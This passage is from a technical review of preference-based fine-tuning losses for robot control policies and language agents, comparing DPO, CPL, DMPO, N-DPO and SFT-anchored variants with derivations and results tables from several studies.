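Another experiment moved each trajectory's total reward to its last step. GRPO did much worse, while SFT and DPO, whose losses contain no rewards, were steadier as the amount of data changed. Surprisingly, some reinforcement learning methods occasionally did better with the reward at the end. Hu and colleagues suggest that, with few trajectories, errors in the value estimates spread backwards from step to step, and that a single final reward gives the estimates a more reliable target. Per-step training is therefore steadier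 when each target is a recorded action, but can be less steady when each target is itself an estimate. *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset* avoids estimating values directly because a value function learned from limited data with sparse rewards can overestimate the value of unfamiliar situations.

Adding a value estimate to an imitation loss worked better than either loss alone. The combined SFT loss is

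$$\lVert a-\pi_\theta(s)\rVert^2-\lambda\,Q(s,\pi_\theta(s)),$$

which resembles the loss that Tu and colleagues used with learned rewards. It raised the full-model average from 336.07 to 372.09. A weight $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1 was usually best, but on the ant task the SFT version got markedly worse as the weight increased. On a larger model with 334 million parameters, the extra term raised the success rate on long robot tasks from 63.8% to 67.8%.

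### Segment preferences on six robot tasks

Hejna and colleagues tested whether preferences add anything to SFT when the recordings are mediocre. They used six MetaWorld tasks and recordings from partly trained policies, with random noise added to the actions. An expert's value function supplied the labels for CPL's 64-step segments, so the labels reflected the quality of the decisions rather than luck.

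There were three main alternatives. SFT first copied all the segments and then only the preferred ones. P-IQL fitted a reward model to the preferences and trained a policy on it with IQL. PPO maximised a learned reward with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and collected 3.84 million extra steps in the simulator. These are the success rates, in percent, with 2,500 segments and a label for every possible pair, about 3.1 million in all:

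| Task | Recordings | SFT | P-IQL | PPO | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 55.6 | 66.9 | 70.6 | 83.7 | 80.0 |
| Button press | 15.6 | 21.6 | 16.2 | 22.7 | 24.5 |
| Door open | 54.0 | 63.3 | 69.0 | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| Drawer open | 60.1 | 62.6 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 83.6 |
| Plate slide | 34.4 | 41.6 | 49.6 | 51.5 | 61.1 |
| Sweep into | 42.3 | 51.9 | 60.6 | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Average | 43.7 | 51.3 | 56.2 | 59.9 | 66.6 |

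CPL beat SFT on every task, by 15 points on average. With 20,000 segments and only 10,000 comparisons, the averages were 51.4 for SFT, 63.1 for P-IQL, 59.6 for PPO and 67.9 for CPL. Having eight times as many segments made almost no difference to SFT, which suggests that the quality of the behaviour it copied limited its performance. Copying only the top 10% or top 5% of episodes, ranked by true reward, did not help either, and those policies averaged about 48%.

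SFT varied less than CPL across the four seeds. Its standard deviation, averaged over tasks, was 2.3 points on the smaller dataset and 2.9 on the larger one, compared with 3.2 and 4.2 for CPL. This is weak evidence with so few seeds, but it fits the expectation that supervised training produces lower but more consistent scores.

PPO was very sensitive to the weight on its KL penalty, which Hejna and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning. They also had to keep the standard deviation of its actions above 0.5 and the learned rewards between 0 and 1. They suspect the problem is worse than in language models because the KL divergence is unstable for continuous actions and because long tasks make the value and gradient estimates noisier.

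P-IQL had a different weakness. Its performance sometimes fell when Hejna and colleagues added more comparisons for the same 5,000 segments but kept the settings they had tuned on 10,000 comparisons. On door opening, the reward model's loss was near zero with two comparisons per segment but about 0.16 with 16, so the old settings no longer trained the reward model well enough. CPL improved with more comparisons on every task except plate slide.

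CPL's advantage over SFT does not show that a plain trajectory-level loss is safe. CPL used segments much shorter than many trajectories, had unusually informative labels, and gave rejected segments only half weight in its loss. The first 200,000 of its 500,000 updates were behaviour cloning, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

The results were less consistent when the labels came from humans. Hejna and colleagues used recordings of a simulated walker and hopper, with 100 or 500 human comparisons per dataset. They first trained a model to predict preferences between whole segments and used it to label many more pairs. "Medium-expert" recordings mix middling and expert behaviour, while "medium-replay" recordings come from a policy as it trained to middling skill. Preference Transformer, the other method in the table, trains IQL on rewards from a transformer.

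| Recordings | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 ± 6.2 | 110.2 ± 0.8 | 109.2 ± 0.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 ± 5.9 | 76.6 ± 3.2 | 48.3 ± 3.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 ± 3.6 | 86.7 ± 6.8 | 109.1 ± 0.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 ± 20.6 | 78.9 ± 10.3 | 72.4 ± 3.1 |

CPL's scores varied less than P-IQL's on all four datasets, including the walker replay data, where CPL's performance was poor but not unstable, at 23 points behind P-IQL. Hejna and colleagues point out that one person had labelled this dataset using rules planned in advance, so the labels may not have followed the regret model. The quality of the recordings may also matter, since DPPO, another method without a reward model, fell behind IQL on medium-quality data. But CPL beat P-IQL on the hopper replay data, so mediocre recordings can't fully explain the walker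 result.

### Copying one's own attempts

A policy that acts in the environment can collect better examples than its original recordings contain, but it may not learn much if it only copies them. The Online Decision Transformer, for example, trains on its own relabelled attempts with a supervised loss. Starting from recordings of random behaviour, it averaged 20.13, while the version Luo and Zhu trained with GRPO averaged 106.71.

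Copying fails here because neither the recordings nor the early attempts contain much good behaviour. GRPO can improve the policy even when all the attempts are bad, as long as some are better than others.

The GRPO version also used more interaction with the simulator, so changing the loss accounts for only part of the gap. Much of that interaction is used only to score the segments. A group of eight 10-step attempts, each followed by a 100-step continuation, would take 880 simulator steps to train on 80 actions. A team with a fast simulator may accept this, but the method can't be run on recordings alone.

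### DPO after SFT in research agents

Developers of language-model agents often start with SFT and then train on preferences. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *OffSeeker*, applying DPO to whole trajectories. Their eight-billion-parameter agent answers difficult questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. They first trained it to copy 33,000 trajectories from stronger models, keeping only those that passed checks on format, correctness and quality.

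The SFT model then made several attempts at each task, and a language model scored them for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. Zhou and colleagues paired each of the top two attempts with each of the bottom two and kept the pairs in which the preferred attempt scored strictly higher. This gave about 21,000 pairs, fixed before DPO training began.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
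| GAIA (text questions) | 47.6 | 51.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| HLE (text questions) | 11.7 | 13.8 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 |

All six scores rose, by 2.2 points on average. If DPO had made no difference and the benchmarks were independent, all six would rise by chance about once in 64 tries. So trajectory-level DPO can improve an agent without an obvious collapse, at least when training starts from a strong supervised model.

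The pairs also avoided several of the problems described earlier. Both attempts in each pair began with the same question, ran to the end and came from the reference policy. The tasks also required fairly few decisions. A stronger model needed 11.2 tool calls on average to answer the training questions, while many control tasks take hundreds of steps. Web searches do not always return the same results, but a simulated robot's small movement errors have more steps over which to build up.

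The main comparison does not include a model that continued with SFT on the preferred attempts alone, so some of the gain may have come from better examples rather than from learning what to avoid. It also reports only final scores, which provide little evidence of how stable training was.

Zhou and colleagues chose offline training largely to save time and money. In their trial, each step of online GRPO took 20 to 30 minutes, and 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees. Bursts of requests could also make the search service fail, a source of instability that a fixed dataset avoids. The benefit of online training after SFT varied widely among the other agents they list. On BrowseComp-ZH, one nine-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 15.7 to 15.1, while a 30-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 28.3 to 44.1.

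## Which changes to the loss make training more stable?

The best-supported change is to add a supervised term that keeps the preferred actions likely. In one set of control experiments, a DPO-style loss without this term ruined a good policy within the first 2% of training. Other changes give the rejected trajectory less weight, correct for differences in length, or limit how much probability a pair can lose. These changes mainly reduce likelihood displacement and the bias from unequal lengths. They do little about luck or credit assignment, because a label on a whole trajectory doesn't show how much each action, or luck, contributed to the outcome.

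### Adding a supervised term

An SFT anchor adds the supervised loss on the preferred trajectory to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma(\beta M_\theta)-\lambda\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t).$$

In the earlier example of a Gaussian policy that moves a gripper, the preference loss alone pushed the mean past the preferred 1 cm and never stopped. For that policy, the anchor is $\lambda$ times half the squared distance from 1 cm, plus a constant. The mean $\mu$ now settles where the two pushes balance:

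$$\lambda(\mu-1)=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\mu).$$

With $\beta=1$, it settles at about 1.23 cm for $\lambda=1$ and about 2.1 cm for $\lambda=0.1$. The overshoot is always less than $\beta/(2\lambda)$, so the ratio of the two settings matters more than either alone. A weak anchor stops the drift but may not prevent displacement. At 2.1 cm, the preferred movement is still about 10% less likely than before training.

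The anchor also helps when displacement comes from shared network weights. Let $c=\beta\sigma(-\beta M_\theta)$ be the coefficient of the preference term's push. One update on a pair changes the winner's log-probability in proportion to

$$(c+\lambda)\lVert g_w\rVert^2-c\,g_w\cdot g_l,$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, as before. The winner now becomes less likely only if $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $(1+\lambda/c)\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.05$, this threshold starts at twice its old value. It keeps rising as the margin grows, because $c$ shrinks and $\lambda$ does not.

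Finally, the anchor breaks ties between policies that have the same preference loss. In the example with three actions, a policy that gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 had the same preference loss as one that put 80% of its probability on an action nobody had compared. The anchor adds $0.69\lambda$ per comparison to the loss of the first policy and $2.30\lambda$ to that of the second.

However, the anchor trains the policy to copy everything in a winning trajectory, including attempt A's missed grasp at the drawer. It also doesn't correct for luck. In the breaking-handle example, copying the winners would make the policy yank 58% of the time, and DPO alone would make it yank 66%. The correct policy yanks 23% of the time, so no mixture of the two losses comes close to it.

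### Safer control policies with an anchor

In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) used an anchored loss to make existing control policies safer. Their 12 simulated tasks include walking robots with speed limits and vehicles that must avoid hazards. Every recording has a reward for doing the task and a cost for unsafe behaviour. They first cloned a reference policy from high-reward recordings, whatever their cost. For each task, they then chose 100 recordings with high reward and acceptable cost as preferred, and 20 with excessive cost as rejected. The recordings stayed fixed, and the policy did not act in the simulator during training.

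Although the labels apply to whole trajectories, the loss compares single actions. At each state in a preferred recording, the program samples an action from the current policy and treats it as worse than the recorded one. At each state in a rejected recording, it treats the sampled action as better. The loss is

$$-\mathbb E_{\substack{(s,a^w)\sim\text{preferred}\\ a^l\sim\pi_\theta}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta M_\theta)+\lambda\log\pi_\theta(a^w\mid s)\big]-\mathbb E_{\substack{(s,a^l)\sim\text{rejected}\\ a^w\sim\pi_\theta}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta M_\theta)\big],$$

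where $M_\theta$ is the margin between the two actions.

Many of these pairs have the wrong label, because a safe recording can contain unsafe actions and the policy may well sample a safe action. Verma and colleagues found that the share of mismatched labels fell over the first 200,000 updates, from about 70% to 62% on a simulated cheetah and from 54% to 38% on a two-legged walker. The share was higher when they instead took the alternative action from a similar state in the opposite set of recordings, where one existed. It fell from 90% to 75% on the cheetah and from 75% to 60% on the walker. Their description of a mismatch is imprecise, so these figures are only a rough estimate of the label noise.

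The experiments used three cost limits and five random seeds. The table shows each method's scores averaged over the 12 tasks. Costs are scaled so that the limit is 1, and the last column gives the number of tasks on which a method's average cost stayed within the limit.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning on the preferred recordings | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 |
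| Preference learning without an anchor | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 |
| SafeDICE (imitation that steers away from unsafe recordings) | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 |
| CPQ (value learning that penalises unsafe actions) | 0.15 | 0.59 | 10 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 |

PREFINE had the lowest average cost and the highest reward of the methods that tried to reduce cost. But its average reward fell by a quarter, so Verma and colleagues overstate the result when they say it retains expert-level performance. In BallRun, where a ball earns reward by rolling fast, reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41. The rejected recordings for that task earned 3.7 times as much reward as the preferred ones, and an anchor can only preserve the reward that the preferred recordings contain.

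When Verma and colleagues removed the anchor in their main ablation, the return collapsed within the first 10,000 updates, whereas their full training runs lasted 500,000. The safety cost fell even lower than with the anchor, so the policy had become safe largely by ceasing to do the task. This is some of the most direct evidence that a DPO-style loss can destroy a good control policy, although it concerns pairs of single actions, not trajectories. The collapse may also depend on the settings, because Verma and colleagues note that unanchored DPO worked badly with a large $\beta$. Across the 12 tasks, the unanchored baseline kept a reward of 0.90 on a four-legged robot but fell to about zero on a swimming robot and a car.

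It is less clear how much the preference term contributed. For the locomotion and navigation tasks in the first of their two simulators, Verma and colleagues used $\lambda=1.6$ and $\beta=0.05$. The preference term's coefficient therefore starts at 0.025, and the anchor's is 64 times as large. The push on the sampled actions also nearly averages out if the program treats them as fixed data, for the same reason that uniform credit cancels in routine states. A weak preference term would explain why training tolerated so many wrong labels, but it would also mean that PREFINE is mostly supervised fine-tuning on safe recordings, with a slight push away from unsafe ones. A run with the anchor alone, starting from the reference policy, would settle the question. The behaviour cloning baseline doesn't, because Verma and colleagues do not describe it as starting from that policy.

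### An anchor for whole trajectories

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added an anchor to DPO on whole trajectories because of the earlier findings on likelihood displacement. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on ten groups of text tasks that require gathering information over several turns, such as twenty questions, Wordle and Minesweeper. For most tasks, the model made 20 attempts. The preferred trajectory was the one that succeeded in the fewest turns, and the rejected one was a random choice from those that failed or took much longer.

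They first fine-tuned the model on 17,181 good trajectories, then applied the anchored loss to 5,260 fixed pairs. The average success rate rose by 47% of its original value, and scores on standard language benchmarks hardly changed. When they left one group of tasks out of training, success on it usually improved too. For example, success at finding the best of several slot machines rose from 42% to 62%. These gains cover both stages of training, so they show that anchored trajectory-level DPO can work but not how much the anchor helped.

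The anchor in this study was also much weaker than PREFINE's, even though its coefficient of 1 looks similar. Tajwar and colleagues average the supervised loss over the tokens the agent wrote, while the DPO term sums its log-ratios. For a trajectory with 1,000 such tokens and $\beta=0.1$, the DPO term would start with a coefficient of 0.05 on each token and the anchor with 0.001. The anchor would become stronger only once $\beta$ times the margin reached about 4.6. Values of $\lambda$ from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers scale their losses in the same way.

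### Giving the rejected segment less weight

Hejna and colleagues keep the preferred actions likely without a separate supervised term. Their CPL loss has no reference policy, and in practice they multiply the rejected segment's score by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{z^w}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\lambda\,\alpha\sum_{z^l}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big).$$

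Unlike the anchor's $\lambda$, this one gives more protection when it is smaller. With $\lambda=1$, lowering every log-probability in both segments by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. With $\lambda=0.5$, the same change lowers the winner's score by twice as much as the loser's contribution, so the loss increases.

The modified loss breaks the tie in the three-action example. With $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the loss is 0.88 for the policy that splits its probability between the two recorded actions and 1.43 for the one that puts 80% on the unrecorded action. More generally, Hejna and colleagues prove that if two comparisons have the same ordinary CPL loss under a fixed policy, the modified loss is lower for the one whose preferred segment is more likely under that policy.

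The factor also stops the runaway mean in the Gaussian example. The score is highest at $\mu=1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 2 cm for $\lambda=0.5$ and 1.33 cm for $\lambda=0.25$. Unlike the stopping point with the anchor, this one doesn't depend on the temperature ($\alpha$ here, $\beta$ in DPO). For discrete actions there may still be no stopping point, because the loss keeps falling as the rejected action's probability approaches zero. The factor also gives only limited protection against the effect of shared weights. The winner becomes less likely if $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2/\lambda$, so $\lambda=0.5$ raises the threshold by a fixed factor of two.

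Hejna and colleagues chose this regulariser because it performed best among those they tried. On the drawer-opening task, CPL did reasonably well at every value of $\lambda$ they tested, though more tuning would have raised its score. Their segments were of equal length, unlike the earlier pair of a 14-step winner and a 50-step loser. For that pair, lowering every log-probability by 0.1 nats raised the margin by 3.6. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 halves the loser's share and reduces this gain to 1.1, so the loss still falls when every action becomes less likely. Preventing this for the pair would take a $\lambda$ below 0.28.

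### Correcting for length

The obvious correction is to divide each trajectory's log-ratio by its length. Shi and colleagues arrive at a related correction, which they call DMPO, from a different objective. As noted earlier, it penalises changes in how often the policy visits each state-action pair. They measure this by the discounted occupancy

$$d^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}w_t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi),\qquad w_t=\frac{\gamma^t}{1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}}.$$

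The ideal occupancy is $d^*(s,a)=\frac1Z\,d^{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$, and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{d^*(s,a)}{d^{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}+\beta\log Z .$$

When we add up the discounted rewards of a trajectory, the constant $\beta\log Z$ is multiplied by $1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}$, which depends on the trajectory's length $T$. Dividing each return by this factor leaves one $\beta\log Z$ per trajectory, so the constants cancel when we compare two trajectories.

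The remaining problem is that nobody knows the occupancies. Shi and colleagues replace the chance of reaching a state by any route with the chance of following the recorded route. The transition probabilities then cancel, and the log-ratio at step $t$ becomes the sum of the policy's log-ratios up to that step. The action at step $k$ appears in the terms for step $k$ and every later step, so its total weight is the coefficient given earlier:

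$$\phi(k,T)=\sum_{t=k}^{T-1}w_t=\frac{\gamma^k(1-\gamma^{T-k})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

Early actions get more weight because they affect the chance of reaching every later state.

This derivation removes the constant but may not equalise the pushes on long and short trajectories. Adding up the weights over all steps shows how much imbalance remains.

| Loss | Total weight, 14 steps | Total weight, 50 steps | Ratio |
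|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level DPO | 14 | 50 | 3.6 |
| DMPO, $\gamma=0.99$ | 7.3 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| DMPO, $\gamma=0.9$ | 5.8 | 9.7 | 1.7 |
| DMPO, $\gamma=0.5$ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

When $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the losing trajectory is longer, lowering every log-probability still reduces the loss. Setting $\gamma=0.5$ removes this imbalance, but the first three steps then get seven eighths of the weight, so Attempt B's mistake at step 41 would have almost no effect on training.

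Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on language agents for online shopping, simple science experiments and household tasks. Each pair consisted of an expert trajectory and an attempt by a model that they had already fine-tuned on expert data. They first kept the poor attempts in which the model repeated actions or wrote meaningless words. DMPO scored higher than DPO in eight of ten comparisons, but the average gain was only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then removed those attempts and obtained these average rewards with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model:

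| Method | Shopping | Science, familiar tasks | Science, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| PPO | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.517 |
| DPO with repeated exploration | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

Most of the improvement over SFT came from training on preferences, which DPO also does. DMPO was clearly ahead of DPO only on the familiar science tasks, and it adds a discount factor, $\gamma$, that has to be tuned. On the shopping task, the best $\gamma$ was small with the noisy attempts and larger with the clean ones, which fits the idea that discounting reduces the influence of noisy steps at the end of failed trajectories.

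Shi and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by dividing the noisy science pairs into three equal-sized groups by the length of the losing trajectory. DPO's performance dropped quickly as the losing trajectories got longer, while DMPO's stayed fairly steady. But the longer failures probably also contained more repeated actions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of noise. Shi and colleagues measured final performance in all these tests and did not look for a collapse during training.

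*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that length normalisation can also do harm. Its method asks a language model to judge which of two responses is better, then weights each token by how much attention the model paid to it, whereas DPO weights all tokens equally. In the standard version of the method, the weights in a response add up to its length. In an ablation, Huang and colleagues made them add up to one, which normalises for length, and raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate.

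| Benchmark | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 60.8 | 62.0 |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 58.3 | 55.7 |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.1 | 44.6 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the normalised loss optimises the average reward per token rather than the total reward, which was the original goal. The preferred and rejected responses in their data were also similar in length, averaging 357 and 366 tokens, so normalisation had little to correct. They tried only one replacement for $\beta$ in this comparison, so a different value might have done better.

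Length normalisation is most useful when failed trajectories last much longer than successful ones. It also stops a pair's weight from fading sooner just because a trajectory has more steps. But if the label depends on a total, such as the energy a robot used, dividing by length changes what the policy learns. Neither simple averaging nor DMPO's weighting helps identify the steps that decided the outcome.

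### What $\beta$ and the reference policy can do

Raising $\beta$ limits how far the margin grows before training slows down, but it doesn't necessarily keep the policy near its starting point. The pair's weight falls to 0.018 once the margin reaches $4/\beta$, which is 40 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 4 nats at $\beta=1$. In the Gaussian example, these margins correspond to means of 40 cm and 4 cm. The preferred trajectory can still become less likely on the way to either margin, because $\beta$ only multiplies the difference between the two log-ratios.

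Early in training, a large $\beta$ may have the opposite effect because it also scales up the first updates. This fits Verma and colleagues' observation that a model trained using unanchored DPO with a large $\beta$ lost its skills at the very start. But the scaling can't fully explain that result, because they used Adam, which largely cancels a constant factor in a loss with only one term.

When the loss also has an anchor, $\beta$ changes the balance between the two terms, and Adam does not cancel that change. Verma and colleagues tried $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 2.0 and $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.95, and got the best results with $\lambda$ of 1.0 or 1.6 and $\beta$ of 0.05 or 0.2. On the walker, a low $\lambda$ with a high $\beta$ gave a low cost but also a low reward. For the Gaussian policy, the limit on the overshoot, $\beta/(2\lambda)$, is 4.75 with the weakest anchor ($\lambda = 0.1$) and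 highest $\beta$ (0.95) they tried, and 0.016 at the settings they chose for the first simulator.

Developers can also replace the reference policy during training. In one experiment with three rounds of data collection, Tajwar and colleagues used the model from the previous round as the new reference. This resets every margin to zero and each pair's weight to one half, so the policy can keep learning. However, the loss no longer ties the policy to the original one, so small drops in probability can add up from round to round.

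### Holding the pair's total probability steady

Im and colleagues take a different approach to displacement. The normalising constant cancels in the DPO loss, so nothing in the loss accounts for probability that moves to responses outside the pair. Nobody can measure all those other responses, but the probability of the two in the pair is easy to compute. Their method, N-DPO, adds a penalty when the total for the pair moves away from its starting value:

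$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^w)+\bar\pi_\theta(y^l)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l)}\right)^2,\qquad \bar\pi(y)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, so $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. N-DPO also averages the log-ratios in the preference term over tokens.

In the paper's example, three responses have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the first two total 0.7. Training could satisfy the preference by moving those two to 0.23 and 0.47, which keeps their total at 0.7 and incurs no penalty. Moving them to 0.10 and 0.20 gives the same preference loss but lowers their total to 0.3, which adds a penalty of $0.72\lambda$.

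An SFT anchor always pushes up the likelihood of the preferred response, while the N-DPO penalty pushes up the likelihood of both responses if their combined likelihood has fallen and pushes it down if it has risen. In the Gaussian example with $\beta=1$, the penalty makes the mean settle at about 1.33 cm for $\lambda=1$ and 1.87 cm for $\lambda=0.1$, fairly close to where the anchor puts it.

On language models, the two remedies produced very different results. Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and measured how often a judge preferred their answers to GPT-4's, with an adjustment for length:

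| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with SFT anchor | N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 23.7 | 20.1 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8 | 21.7 | 4.1 | 25.0 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 9.9 |

The anchored Llama model also ranked the preferred response higher in only 38% of test pairs, worse than guessing. One possible reason is that UltraFeedback's responses come from many different models, some weaker than the model being trained. Copying the preferred responses would then make a good model worse, much as PREFINE's anchor lowered its reward in BallRun. The result is somewhat uncertain because Im and colleagues list two very different scores, 76.4 and 93.5, for the anchored Llama model on an earlier version of the benchmark.

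The N-DPO penalty itself seems to help. When Im and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero but kept the length normalisation, all nine of their AlpacaEval scores fell, by between 0.03 and 2.8 points. On Llama with the penalty, the preferred responses stayed about as likely throughout training, and the few tokens that had lost most of their probability under DPO lost less. On Mistral, however, the 5% of tokens whose log-probability fell most lost an average of 6.0 nats with N-DPO and 4.1 with DPO, although the two runs used different learning rates and values of $\beta$.

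These experiments all used single answers to single prompts. In a long control task, the averaging in N-DPO could hide a large drop in log-probability at the step that matters most. Suppose the log-probability of a preferred 50-step trajectory falls by 10 nats at the grasp and doesn't change at any other step. The average falls by only 0.2 nats per step. If the preferred and rejected trajectories started with equal averages and the rejected one has not changed, the penalty at $\lambda=0.1$ is about 0.0009. An SFT anchor with the same $\lambda$, summed over the steps, would add 1.0 to the loss.

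## Does it help to compare shorter pieces or collect different pairs?

Both can help, but most of the gains are a few points, and few experiments changed only one thing. Language agents and robot policies usually did somewhat better when training compared single actions, groups of actions or stages instead of whole trajectories. The source of the pairs also matters. In a study of traffic models, training on pairs of the model's own samples improved the model, but training on pairs of a real recording and a sample did not. Shorter comparisons take more work because a person or a program has to judge each piece, and a judgement based on one or two attempts may reflect only luck.

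### Groups of actions

Gao and colleagues consider whole-trajectory comparisons stable but coarse. They find comparisons at every step more focused but noisy, because a limited budget allows only a few test runs per decision. Their method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), adds comparisons between groups of consecutive actions.

If the task is to put a clean apple in the fridge, one group might be walking to the sink and washing the apple. To score each expert group and the reference policy's matching group, the program has the reference policy finish the task five times from where that group ended, then averages the results. This avoids the earlier problem with unfinished segments.

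The expert's group always counts as the preferred one. The scores determine which pairs to keep and how to order them, so that training starts with short groups whose scores differ widely and gradually adds longer groups and pairs with closer scores. But five runs give only a rough score. If both groups lead to success half the time, the measured gap between them has a standard error of about 0.32, while the boundaries between difficulty levels are only 0.3 apart.

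The full loss adds up four terms: behaviour cloning, trajectory-level DPO, group-level DPO, and the "step-level" DPO on long continuations. Gao and colleagues tested it on household tasks of up to 30 turns, and on online shopping and database queries of up to 10. They compared it with ETO, which applies DPO to whole trajectories, and IPR, which uses the step-level comparisons. Another baseline, RFT, adds the model's own successes to the supervised data. All the preference pairs were fixed before training. These are the average scores over three seeds for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters:

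| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.01 ± 0.43 | 60.93 ± 0.71 |
| RFT | 53.79 ± 0.40 | 62.18 ± 0.11 |
| ETO (whole trajectories) | 55.43 ± 0.86 | 63.47 ± 0.47 |
| IPR (continuations from each step) | 55.49 ± 0.78 | 63.82 ± 0.69 |
| HPL, three equal groups per trajectory | 58.45 ± 0.60 | 65.20 ± 0.38 |
| HPL, groups of three actions | 56.74 ± 0.79 | 66.29 ± 0.54 |
| HPL, cuts where the policy is uncertain | 56.95 ± 0.44 | 66.93 ± 0.43 |
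| HPL, cuts chosen by GPT-4o | 59.44 ± 0.63 | 67.28 ± 0.47 |

ETO and IPR have nearly the same scores, which vary about equally between seeds. These results don't show the supposed trade-off between a stable signal and a focused one, perhaps because IPR's comparisons also cover many actions at once.

HPL leads both by about four points, mostly because of the household tasks. With HPL, the larger model completed 82.6% of these tasks in familiar rooms and 84.1% in new ones, compared with 72.6% and 77.9% with ETO. The gains on shopping and databases were only one or two points. This fits the idea that shorter comparisons matter more in longer tasks, although the three benchmarks also differ in other ways.

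The order of training explains much of the lead. When Gao and colleagues used all the group pairs from the start, the larger model's average fell from 67.8 to 65.3. It was 66.7 when they ordered the pairs only by length, and 66.9 when they ordered them only by difficulty. They also removed each DPO term in turn, and removing the group-level term lowered scores the most on every benchmark. But the ordering applies only to the group pairs, so removing that term also removed the ordering.

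They offer a theoretical argument as well. It says that groups of $k$ actions reduce the variance of the measured loss by a factor of roughly $T/k$, while adding a bias of at most $\epsilon$, if

$$k=\left\lceil\log_\gamma\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{2\beta R_{\max}}\right\rceil,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the maximum reward. With their $\beta$ of 0.3, a maximum reward of 1 and a permitted bias of 0.1, this requires groups of 39 actions at $\gamma=0.9$ and 637 at $\gamma=0.99$. Their longest episodes have 30 turns, and they describe their tasks as having $\gamma$ close to 1. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover groups of three actions, and the case for such groups rests on the experiments.

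### The model's own likely mistake

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) shortens the comparison to a single action. Chen and Yuille first train a language model on expert trajectories with SFT and freeze a copy as the reference policy. They then run five rounds of preference training. At the start of each round, the current model proposes four actions for each state in a sample from the expert trajectories. The program discards any proposal that it cannot parse or that is equivalent to the expert's action. The most probable remaining proposal becomes the rejected action, and the expert's action is the preferred one.

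The program never carries out the proposed actions, so the method needs no environment. The states come from fixed recordings, but the rejected actions change each round, so the model spends less of its training on old failures. PREFINE, from the previous section, also samples actions from the current policy, but it does not check whether they match the recorded ones. Agentic-DPO does check, but an action that differs from the expert's may be just as good, and the method still trains the model against it.

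The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta M_\theta}{\sqrt{\max(|a^w|,|a^l|)}}\right)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(a^w\mid s),$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an action, $\beta=0.008$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The second term is an SFT anchor.

Because an agent writes its actions as text, two actions can differ in format as well as in substance, and DPO does not separate the differences that matter from those that don't. Chen and Yuille therefore rewrite the recordings in several ways that leave the decision unchanged. For example, they may change the format or tool name of a call that looks up a customer, and they always apply the same change to both actions in a pair. They also insert a failed call and its error message into some histories, so that the model also trains on the expert's action in a state that follows a mistake.

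They tested the method on tool use, on a simulated shop assistant that serves customers over many turns (τ-bench retail), and on choosing the right element of a web page. These are the scores for a nine-billion-parameter model, averaged over three seeds:

| Method | Tool use | Shop assistant | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.5 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| SFT with rewriting | 92.2 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
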